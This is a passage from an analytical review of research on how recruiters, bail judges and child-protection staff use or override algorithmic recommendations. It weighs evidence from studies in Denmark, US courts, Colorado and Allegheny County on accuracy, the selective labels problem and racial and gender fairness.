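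In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. Selective adherence may therefore be a general tendency in how people take advice, which algorithms neither cause nor remove.

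A third experiment, with civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The effect may also be less reliable than it appeared in the second experiment.

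Later hiring experiments have not settled the matter. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, showed 260 people biased or unbiased recommendations about applicants with German or Turkish backgrounds. About 60 per cent did not notice the bias. According to Wilson and colleagues' discussion of the experiment, people relied less on the recommendations once they noticed it. This gives some support to the idea that people can correct unfair advice if they see that it is unfair.

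*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* (2022) found that participants in Germany often chose candidates of foreign origin when they had no advice, but were less likely to choose such a candidate when the AI recommended one. The paper suggests algorithm aversion as the explanation. Whatever the reason, an employer who had introduced this AI to help minority applicants would have harmed them. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, neither people's stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations predicted how far they followed the AI.

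Taken together, these results make selective adherence a real possibility in any given office, but not something to assume. Plain reluctance to take advice may be the more common problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. The cadets' lower figure did not come with any similar reduction in their reluctance to follow correct advice. (These are shares of all trials, so they also depend on how often the advice was wrong.)

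### A Danish job portal

The most encouraging evidence comes from recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they may use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Recruiters looked at the recommendations for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped them for the other 21,695.

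Kaya and Bogers take everyone whose CV was online that month and divide the share of women who were contacted by the share of men who were. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being contacted. To assess the AI alone, they suppose that Jobindex automatically contacted its top recommendations for each job, and that it contacted as many people as the recruiter did.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's contact rate divided by men's |
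|---|---|
| AI alone (top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone (recommendations skipped) | 0.813 |
| Recruiters with AI, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – contacts from the recruiter's later searches | 0.876 |

On this measure, recruiters with the AI did better than recruiters alone or the AI alone, which would be complementarity in fairness. The gain over recruiters alone is 0.041 (0.854 − 0.813). The paper's text gives it as 0.063, but that is the difference between the later searches and recruiters alone (0.876 − 0.813). The text also describes the gain as statistically significant, and it is unclear whether that holds for the correct figure of 0.041.

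More seriously, recruiters decided for themselves when to consult the AI, based partly on the industry and how difficult the job looked. If they consulted it more for jobs that suit more of the women in the database, the ratio would rise even if the AI had no effect on the recruiters.

The AI's lists suggest that this happened. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for jobs where recruiters looked at them and 0.699 for all jobs. Given the number of jobs of each kind, the ratio must have been roughly 0.68 where recruiters didn't look. The same calculation for the full lists of 100 gives 0.66 where recruiters looked and about 0.61 where they didn't. The AI produced these lists before any recruiter used them, so the difference of 0.03 to 0.05 probably reflects the jobs. That difference is about as large as the entire gain of 0.041. The calculation is rough, because the published figures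 are averages of monthly ratios, but it leaves little reason to think that consulting the AI made recruiters fairer.

The comparison within the jobs where recruiters used the list is more convincing. The full list had a ratio of 0.66, and the contacts recruiters picked from it had a ratio of 0.79. Picking at random would have left the ratio about the same, so the recruiters chose a more balanced group than the AI had offered them. There was no sign that they chose worse candidates, since jobs with more balanced contacts got very slightly more positive replies.

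But the recruiters could not see names, photos or gender, so it is unlikely that many were deliberately correcting a bias against women, although a CV can give clues to a candidate's gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned its bias from the years when recruiters did see names and photos. If so, today's recruiters may be fairer than the AI mainly because Jobindex now hides the information that biased earlier recruiters. This supports the premise that people and algorithms make different errors, but it is weaker evidence that people can recognise unfair advice.

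It also isn't certain how unfair the advice was. Kaya and Bogers call their measure conditional demographic parity, which is supposed to compare equally qualified people, but their main analysis compares everyone with a CV online, so it is an ordinary comparison of selection rates. If fewer women than men in the database were qualified for the advertised jobs, even a fair recruiter would have a ratio below 1.

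Occupation probably isn't the whole explanation, because men were also more likely than women to be contacted within 85 per cent of job categories. The ratio was 0.59 for CVs in electrical work, 1.39 for executive management and 2.43 for medical secretaries, so the overall average doesn't show the large gaps in both directions. Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies eventually hired.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests

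In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) examined how new hires turned out at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Some managers often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

The managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires than managers with similar applicants who made fewer, judged by how long the new workers stayed. If the exceptions had reflected useful private information about the applicants, they should have led to better hires. Some individual exceptions may have been wise, but the managers seem to have been mistaken or biased more often than they were well informed.

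This is evidence about the quality of overrides, not about fairness between groups, because a manager's poor exceptions could affect men and women equally. Workers who stay longer are also not necessarily better. But the study weakens a common argument for discretion, that experienced people know things about applicants that a test cannot capture, because they may well know such things and still use them badly.

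Algorithms can also be fairer than recruiters, unlike at Jobindex, where the recruiters appeared to be fairer. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli (2022) in which automated résumé screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with recruiters' manual screening. The study did not test recruiters and the algorithm together. But when the algorithm is that much fairer, a recruiter who freely overrides it has more room to make decisions less fair than to improve them.

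### Why the results differ

The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment barely followed their AI, while Wilson and colleagues' participants followed theirs almost completely. Several differences in design could explain this. Wilson and colleagues told people they wanted to know whether the AI agreed with humans and saved time, and didn't warn them about discrimination. Their candidates were also nearly interchangeable, whereas Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants differed visibly in education, income and interview scores, which gave people their own reasons for choosing.

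Gaudeul and colleagues also asked participants to state which characteristics they valued, and showed them a summary of their answers, before they made any choices. People like to be consistent with what they have just said. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes this point about experiments on judges, and models how far someone follows an algorithm as partly a product of the experiment's design. If that is right, neither 55 per cent nor 90 per cent is a general fact about how people respond to AI. An employer who asks recruiters to write down their criteria first might see less influence from the algorithm, for better or worse. (Explaining the algorithm's reasoning is another popular idea, but *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024) reports in its title what happened in one personnel-selection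 task.)

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes three ways in which people might change as they gain experience with an algorithm: they could come to follow it too readily, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when to trust it. A short experiment can miss all three, and so can a longer one that randomizes, case by case, whether to show the advice. If repeated exposure makes people more likely to follow an algorithm, those who see it in only half their cases will develop the habit more slowly than those who see it every time. The paper shows that such an experiment will then underestimate the effect of a reasonably accurate algorithm, and that the error grows as the experiment goes on.

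Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study saw advice three times, and those in Gaudeul and colleagues' study saw it 12 times. Neither group learned how any of their choices had turned out. Jobindex's recruiters worked with the AI for more than two years, and the ratio for jobs where they consulted it rose during that time. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters learned the strengths and weaknesses of its recommendations. But the ratio for the AI's top recommendations also rose, even though nobody retrained it, which suggests that the mix of people in the CV database had changed.

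## Whether overriding an algorithm adds knowledge or bias: judges

Unlike Jobindex, courts often learn how their decisions turned out, because they can see whether a defendant they released before trial came back for the hearing or was arrested again. Bail is therefore a good test of premise 3, that people's overrides do not add bias of their own. Judges often override risk scores, and in many courts defendants are assigned a judge largely by chance.

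Two of the best studies differ on whether judges do better than algorithms, but both results can be true. In one American city, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm that advised them. In a Wisconsin county, the judge seems to have done better than the algorithm.

### The outcomes that courts never see

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 (15 per cent) miss a court date or commit a new offence. An algorithm would also have released 80, but it would have detained ten people whom the judge released, three of whom went on to offend, and released ten whom the judge detained. Would the algorithm have done better?

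The court's records don't show whether the people on the algorithm's list would have offended at a lower rate than those the judge released. The judge released 70 of the 80 people on the algorithm's list, and nine of them offended. The other ten were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done. The algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 11 per cent (9 in 80), if none of the ten would have offended, to 24 per cent (19 in 80), if all of them would have. The judge's rate of 15 per cent falls within that range.

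This is the selective labels problem. Assuming that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same score may not solve it. If the judge detained them because of information that their scores didn't reflect, such as a threat to a witness, they may have been much more dangerous than their scores suggested, and the assumption would hide the knowledge that overrides are supposed to add.

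### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10 per cent did better in both accuracy and fairness. The more detailed figures below come from the 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues, which has the same split.

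The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for people who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

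A judge might override the algorithm because they want to release more people than its designers did, or because they disagree about which people are risky. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure only the second reason, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80 per cent who had the lowest risk scores.

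To get round the selective labels problem, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned similar defendants to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. A very lenient judge releases nearly everyone with a score below a given cut-off, so that judge's cases show how the whole group behaves when free. Where no judge was that lenient, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the line to 100 per cent. They estimated that 13.8 per cent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing would miss court or have a new arrest, compared with 14.7 per cent of all defendants.

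The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released missed court or were arrested again. On average, a judge's rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been if it had released the same share of defendants.

Among the people judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or had a new arrest, higher than the estimate of 14.7 per cent for all defendants. This implies that judges were detaining people who were less risky than the ones they let go. From these figures, only about 9 per cent of detained defendants would have done so if released, but the margin of error on the 14.7 per cent means the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 20 per cent. For the same reason, the paper's claim that 69 per cent of judges did worse than random choice is much less secure than its claim that 90 per cent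 did worse than the algorithm.

The judges might have been pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violence, and accepting more missed court dates as the price. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. They were also similar within racial groups. (An arrest is not proof of a crime, so if the police arrest one group more readily, that bias affects the yardstick for judges and algorithm alike.)

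The researchers measured unwarranted disparity by comparing how often white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct were free before trial. About a third of the judges had a smaller disparity than the algorithm, so most judges' overrides did not make decisions fairer. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, though they did not eliminate the disparity.

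A judge who does better than an algorithm on this measure can still be unfair, because the algorithm itself may be unfair. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates that a bail algorithm built on New York City data would recommend release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, even though the algorithm did not use race.

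### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked similar in the data that the algorithm used. Judges' experience, party, race, gender and background as a prosecutor did not predict whether they were among the better ones, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be.

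The difference seems to come from how judges used private information. This was mostly the rest of the form, because the judges generally decided before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people with aggravating factors that did predict it. They relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

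Some overrides were reactions to events unrelated to the defendant. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, that judge's release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. It fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Only the weaker judges reacted this way. Premise 3 clearly fails here, because one person's alleged crime led these judges to jail unrelated people, most of them non-white.

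The researchers also asked judges how much weight they gave to 19 factors when deciding whether to require money bail, and 28 judges answered. The better judges were 19 points less likely to say they gave above-average weight to demographic factors, and the difference came mainly from race. They were 16 points more likely to stress factors such as mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. With so few judges, the result on demographic factors falls just short of statistical significance.

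The "better" group probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges are noisy, and the researchers excluded a judge from the group only if there was at least a 90 per cent probability that the judge did worse. But the group as a whole had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so skill seems to be real and fairly stable.

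### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Every judge in that city had the algorithm's advice, so the study cannot show whether the advice helped them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that scores defendants from their age and criminal history. The judge then decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature, with no upfront payment. They analyzed 1,891 first arrests.

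Randomisation is another way around the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge sees the assessment in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and doesn't see it in another 1,000. The judge releases 620 people who stay out of trouble in the first group and 600 in the second. Nobody knows how many people in total would have stayed out of trouble if released, but random assignment should have put about the same number in each group. The judge must therefore have required unnecessary cash bail from about 20 fewer people when the assessment was available.

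In the real trial, the assessment had some influence on the judge but brought no detectable benefit. The judge agreed with its recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without seeing it and in 75.5 per cent after seeing it. The rates of unnecessary cash bail and of releases followed by a new crime did not change significantly, overall or among white or non-white defendants.

According to the case counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge required cash bail in 25.2 per cent of cases without the assessment and 25.6 per cent with it. The tool therefore changed who had to post cash bail, with almost no effect on how many people did.

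The assessment was much harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases. It never decided a case alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had, as in the example of the ten detained defendants. Even at best, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judge did.

This was true overall and for non-white defendants, for whom the assessment would also have made more errors in total. For white defendants, the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers do not report a test of the difference between the two groups, so this does not establish that the assessment was worse for one than the other. But it does suggest that the judge's disagreements with the assessment spared a good number of non-white people from cash bail they did not need. Departing from the assessment probably made decisions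 in this court fairer.

The published article makes weaker claims about race than the preprint. The preprint described the tool's harshness as "particularly strong for non-white arrestees" and reported more errors for them, both for any new crime and for violent crime alone. The article drops that phrase, and its main text covers only new crime of any kind, where it also reports more errors for non-white defendants.

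The judge was clearly better overall only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. If the two errors are equally bad, the data do not show whether the judge was better. For violent crime, the preprint gives a threshold of only 0.35, but violent crime is so rare that most cash bail looks unnecessary by that measure. The researchers present these interim results, from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, as an illustration of their method.

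### How both results can be true

An invented example shows how a judge can do worse than an algorithm in one comparison and better in the other. Of 100 defendants, 20 would offend if released. The judge detains 20 people, six of whom would have offended. The algorithm ranks people by risk more accurately than the judge, but its designers set a strict cut-off.

| | Detained | Detained unnecessarily | Released and offended | Total errors |
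|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 20 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Algorithm at its own cut-off | 40 | 27 | 7 | 34 |

The algorithm does better than the judge under Angelova and colleagues' method, which compares the first two rows. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method compares the first row with the third, and there the judge does better if the two errors are equally bad. Someone who thought a new offence was twice as bad as an unnecessary detention would narrowly prefer the algorithm, even at its own cut-off.

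The real tools differed in how strict they were relative to the judges. The mid-Atlantic tool recommended detention for 16 per cent of defendants, and the judges there detained 17 per cent. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the tool recommended cash bail for over a third of defendants, while the judge set it for a quarter. A more lenient cut-off might have made the Wisconsin tool competitive, but the trial did not test one.

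The mid-Atlantic court also built its tool from data on its own defendants, while Dane County used one designed for many places. The studies measured different outcomes too, since some people who are assigned cash bail pay it and go home rather than being detained. And if one judge in ten can beat an algorithm even at the same release rate, a trial with so few decision-makers may have happened to include one of those judges.

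An agency can better judge whether its staff know things that the algorithm does not by using the same-rate comparison, while the comparison with the tool as it stands better indicates what would happen if the agency removed its staff and left the cut-off alone. A person who mostly corrects a badly chosen cut-off is useful, but changing the cut-off would be cheaper and would treat everyone alike.

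### Overriding and being blamed

An override can reflect knowledge or error, but it can also reflect what a judge expects to happen if a decision goes wrong. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined a Kentucky law of June 2011 that recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could get the risk level before the law, and the formula behind it did not change. If judges responded only to information, the recommendation should have made no difference.

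After the law introduced the recommendation, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31 per cent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Part of the rise may be due to another provision of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level, though Albright estimates that they were already doing so in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off.

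Albright's explanation begins with the selective labels problem, which affects the public as well as researchers. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. When a judge jails someone who would have been harmless, nobody can. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant offends if released without money bail, and *M* the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let *q* be the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge will require money bail when

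*p·M* > *q·D*

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *M* is 100, *q* is 0.5 and *D* is 30. Then *pM* is 20 and *qD* is 15, so the judge requires money. If the legislature has recommended leniency, the judge can point to the recommendation if the release goes badly. If that reduces *M* to 60, *pM* falls to 12, and the judge releases the same defendant even though the risk hasn't changed.

The Kentucky results fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one in which judges do what a legislature recommends, or avoid having to give a reason for departing from it, even one as short as "flight risk". Albright is more cautious in the current abstract than in the 2025 draft, and attributes the effect to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this more general possibility, in which a recommendation becomes a default that is burdensome to depart from.

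A recommendation can also have the opposite effect, because a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain is more exposed to blame than a judge who had no recommendation. Albright cites Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal after someone given a low bail went on to commit a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. In Dane County, among people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the judge released 57 per cent when the recommendation was hidden and 48 per cent when it was visible. The judge may have released fewer people to avoid blame, or because of the information in the scores.

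This complicates premise 3. A judge may have good private information in a defendant's favour and still not act on it, and the overrides judges do make will tend to be safe for them. As Albright points out, it also offers another explanation for why judges became harsher after seeing a violent case, which is that they may have expected more scrutiny.

If some judges follow lenient recommendations more than others, the benefits may not reach all groups equally. Albright's 2023 draft reported that the Kentucky recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The abstracts of later versions do not include this result, so whether the recommendations widened the gap remains an open question.

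### Is leniency to the young a mistake?

*Breaking open the “black box”* (Sawyer, 2018) gives the example of a 19-year-old woman who helps her friends steal a car. At sentencing, her age raises her risk score because young people are more likely to reoffend, but many judges count it in her favour because she is less mature and more easily led.

Virginia's judges faced this conflict when the state gave them a risk assessment to use in sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but also systematically departed from the recommendations. An abstract of an earlier draft describes judges as systematically lenient to young defendants despite their high risk. The tool produced no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

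Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but young people would have received longer sentences. The judges' leniency toward young people was an error if judged only as a prediction of reoffending, but the tool's recommendations may have been wrong about what those young people deserved.

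(Overrides are not the whole reason for the disappointing results. The Washington Informer reports Stevenson and Doleac's further point that risk scores account for very little of the difference between people who reoffend and people who don't, however good the conditions.)

Whether an override adds knowledge or bias depends partly on which goals judges may legally pursue. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail judges may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases a high-risk 19-year-old out of sympathy is pursuing a goal that the law excludes. At sentencing, judges may consider several goals, and a tool that predicts reoffending covers only one of them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy may not be the most important goal of a judicial system.

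But one could excuse almost any override by saying that the judge had another aim. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) lists age, gender and race together as factors, besides the risk of reoffending, that judges considered even when they had a risk assessment. Few people would accept leniency towards white defendants as a legitimate aim. In the data, it looks the same as leniency that serves a legitimate aim, because both appear as overrides that favour one group at a given score.

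Three facts would help distinguish a legitimate aim from bias: whether the law permits the aim, whether judges would state it openly, and whether they apply it evenly. A judge who treats youth as a reason for mercy should do so for Black and white 19-year-olds alike. If only the white defendants benefit, the overrides are biased even if the aim is legitimate. Stevenson and Doleac's published abstract reports no results by race, so it does not show whether Virginia's judges treated young Black and white defendants alike.

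A state can pursue even a legitimate aim without relying on overrides, because it has wide discretion over what to recommend at each level of predicted risk. Kentucky recommended leniency for every score below 14, although Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Virginia could likewise keep its risk estimates unchanged and recommend lighter sentences for young people at any given level of risk. A 19-year-old would then get the same allowance in every courtroom, instead of one that depends on her judge.

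A rule of this kind can account for the defendant's age, but not for whether her friends pressured her into the theft, unless somebody records that and decides how much it should count. Judges will still have to weigh such facts themselves, and the evidence from bail suggests that some will do it much better than others.

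## Whether an algorithm can reduce the bias of its users: child protection

In the bail studies, some judges were biased in how they used an algorithm's advice. Premise 4 is about the opposite possibility, that advice reduces the bias people would otherwise show. The best evidence for this comes from child protection, and includes two randomised trials. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that when social workers could see a risk score, children came to less harm and the workers investigated Black children with low scores much less often. But only 170 of the children were Black, and two larger studies of Allegheny County's tool have conflicting results on whether it changed the racial gap at all.

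### What the score predicts

Staff have only a few minutes to decide whether a report needs an investigation. An unnecessary visit can frighten and stigmatise a family, while a missed one can leave a child in danger. Ideally a score would estimate how likely the child is to suffer abuse or neglect. Nobody records abuse and neglect reliably, so designers train the tools to predict something agencies do record, which in Colorado and Allegheny is removal from home.

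Removal is a decision by the authorities, so an accurate prediction of it can still be unfair. Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 reported children, of whom 100 are in serious danger. The authorities remove 60 of those 100 children in group A and 40 in group B, because they watch group A more closely. An algorithm that predicted removals correctly would give group A an average risk of 6 per cent and group B 4 per cent, although the danger is the same. Both tools leave out race, but this doesn't solve the problem if the facts they use, such as earlier reports, reflect closer watching of one group.

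There is evidence of this kind of bias in removals. A Michigan study by Baron, Doyle and colleagues found that reports about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children at the same risk of further maltreatment (cited in Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*).

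Other prediction targets can be worse than removal. Allegheny's first tool also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, and staff saw whichever of the two scores was higher. A worried teacher or a hostile neighbour can make a new report, but removing a child there requires a court order. The county later stopped using new reports as a target. Its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

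Grimon and Mills checked the Colorado score against hospital records that its developers did not have. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, and the pattern held across the main racial, ethnic and income groups. The score therefore helps predict danger, but this doesn't prove that a score of 15 means the same level of danger for a Black child as for a white one.

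### A randomised trial in Colorado

The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Households were randomly assigned either to a group whose scores staff could see or to a control group, and they stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. For the control group, staff opened the same screen but saw no score.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. They built an index of harm from six measures, including urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits and visits connected with drugs or alcohol. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were visible, a difference that is just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). They had registered the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results, though the weakest was only marginally significant.

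Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child. This is the trial's best-known figure, but by itself it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). The share of children with the most extreme harm fell from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent. This relative drop is very large, but it amounts to about 20 children, and Grimon and Mills had not planned the comparison in advance.

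The results on fairness are less certain. Without the tool, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others. With it, these gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller, but none of the reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps combined, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how they used their statistical software. They also calculate that someone who thought a large widening as likely as a large narrowing before the trial could mostly rule out afterwards that the tool widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income.

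The most direct evidence for premise 4 comes from the investigations. Among children with below-median scores in the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Since teams investigated about 30 per cent of children overall, this gap implies that they investigated nearly every low-scoring Black child. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children.

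That striking result rests on very few children. Only 3.6 per cent of the sample was Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 Black children. With numbers this small, an estimate that stands out is likely to be too large. Across all Black children, the tool reduced investigations by 13 points, and even that estimate is imprecise. Grimon and Mills found no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm as a result, but they could have detected only a large increase.

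### How a score can help people who don't follow it

Teams investigated high- and low-scoring children at about the same rate with or without the tool, and the total number of investigations did not rise, so the tool did not work by sending investigators to high-scoring children. Teams can have good reasons not to follow the score. The law often requires a visit because of the new allegation alone. The score also predicts how bad things will get, while the team has to decide where a visit would help. A high-scoring child may gain little from another visit, since the agency had already investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the past year.

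Even so, teams with the tool chose better. The children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than children the control teams left alone, although this difference is only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent in the control group. The investigators did not see the scores, so they probably found more injuries because they visited different children, not because they looked harder.

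Grimon and Mills suggest that the score changed what teams paid attention to. Because it summed up a long and disorganised family history, teams had more time to consider information the algorithm lacked. Suppose a team hears that a toddler has a bruise and finds nine old reports in the file. Without a score, the team may spend most of its discussion working out how much those reports matter, which leaves less time to ask what has changed, such as whether the mother has a new partner or the father has just won custody.

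The teams' notes give this idea some support. When teams had the tool, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss or where the notes expressed uncertainty. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the differences are small and the notes are rough.

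A visible score might also help by reminding people to think about family history, whatever the number. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out, but they can rule out that opening the tool was enough, because that happened in the control group too. A temporary fault also hid the score for 11 per cent of the children who should have had a visible one, and those children did no better than the control group.

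The transcripts from Douglas County fit this account well. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers noticed only very high or very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they complained that it put too much weight on history and missed the context. A team that argues this way is discussing information that the score lacks, and that discussion may be useful even when the team rejects the score.

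Attention explains the better choice of cases more easily than the results for Black children. For those children, teams seem to have responded to the low score itself. Grimon and Mills suggest that it prompted teams to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children instead of with a stereotype. If so, the tool restrained bias in much the way proposed in premise 4.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

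The trial could not let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best results it could plausibly have achieved. They ranked the control group by score and assumed that the algorithm would have selected the top 30 per cent for investigation, about the share that teams investigated.

Suppose there are 100 children, and the algorithm's 30 include only 10 of the teams' 30. The outcomes are already known for the 10 children both would investigate and for the 50 neither would. That leaves two groups of 20:

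- For the 20 whom only the teams investigated, Grimon and Mills assume that skipping the visit would have done no harm. This favours the algorithm.
- For the 20 whom only the algorithm would investigate, they subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred. If a visit prevents 0.3 units of harm per child, the average across all 100 children falls by 0.06. A child who had no hospital visits cannot improve, so the real calculation gives the algorithm less credit than this.

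The researchers repeated the calculation for a range of possible benefits. For realistic benefits, teams with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm's best case, but the difference could easily be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. On harm, a safer conclusion is that they did at least about as well as the algorithm alone would under assumptions that favor it.

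Grimon and Mills also asked whether a rule should have required teams to investigate the highest-scoring children. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule might have caught some bad mistakes. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, which suggests they were already doing voluntarily most of what a rule could have achieved.

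Comparing investigation rates needs fewer assumptions, because it only requires counting the children the algorithm would have picked. The algorithm alone would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the teams did without it. Teams with the tool had smaller gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income than the algorithm alone would have had, though some estimates are imprecise. These comparisons and the fall in investigations of low-scoring Black children make up the paper's case for complementarity in fairness.

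But these are gaps in selection rates. Hispanic and low-income children in the control group suffered more harm than others, so an algorithm that selected them for investigation more often may have been responding to real danger. Grimon and Mills estimate, however, that the extra investigations would not have reduced harm to these children any further. That estimate depends on the same guesses about how much a visit helps, and it assumes that visits help every group equally.

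### Allegheny County: a narrower gap, or the same one?

Data from Allegheny County reveal more about race, because about half of the county's reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's launch in August 2016. They left out reports of abuse that state law requires the county to investigate, so most of the remaining reports concern neglect. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 percentage points smaller.

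The overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly came back. Among reports with the highest scores, it fell by 6 points from 9.2 and stayed down. For most of these reports, staff investigate by default and need a supervisor's approval not to. The default may therefore have done more than the score to narrow the gap, and a tool without such a default might not have the same effect.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at removals from home within three months. They used the abuse reports as a comparison group, since staff had to investigate those whatever the score. Relative to that group, the racial gap in removals fell by 1.7 points, or about half. The estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although a simpler before-and-after comparison gives a similar figure with more certainty.

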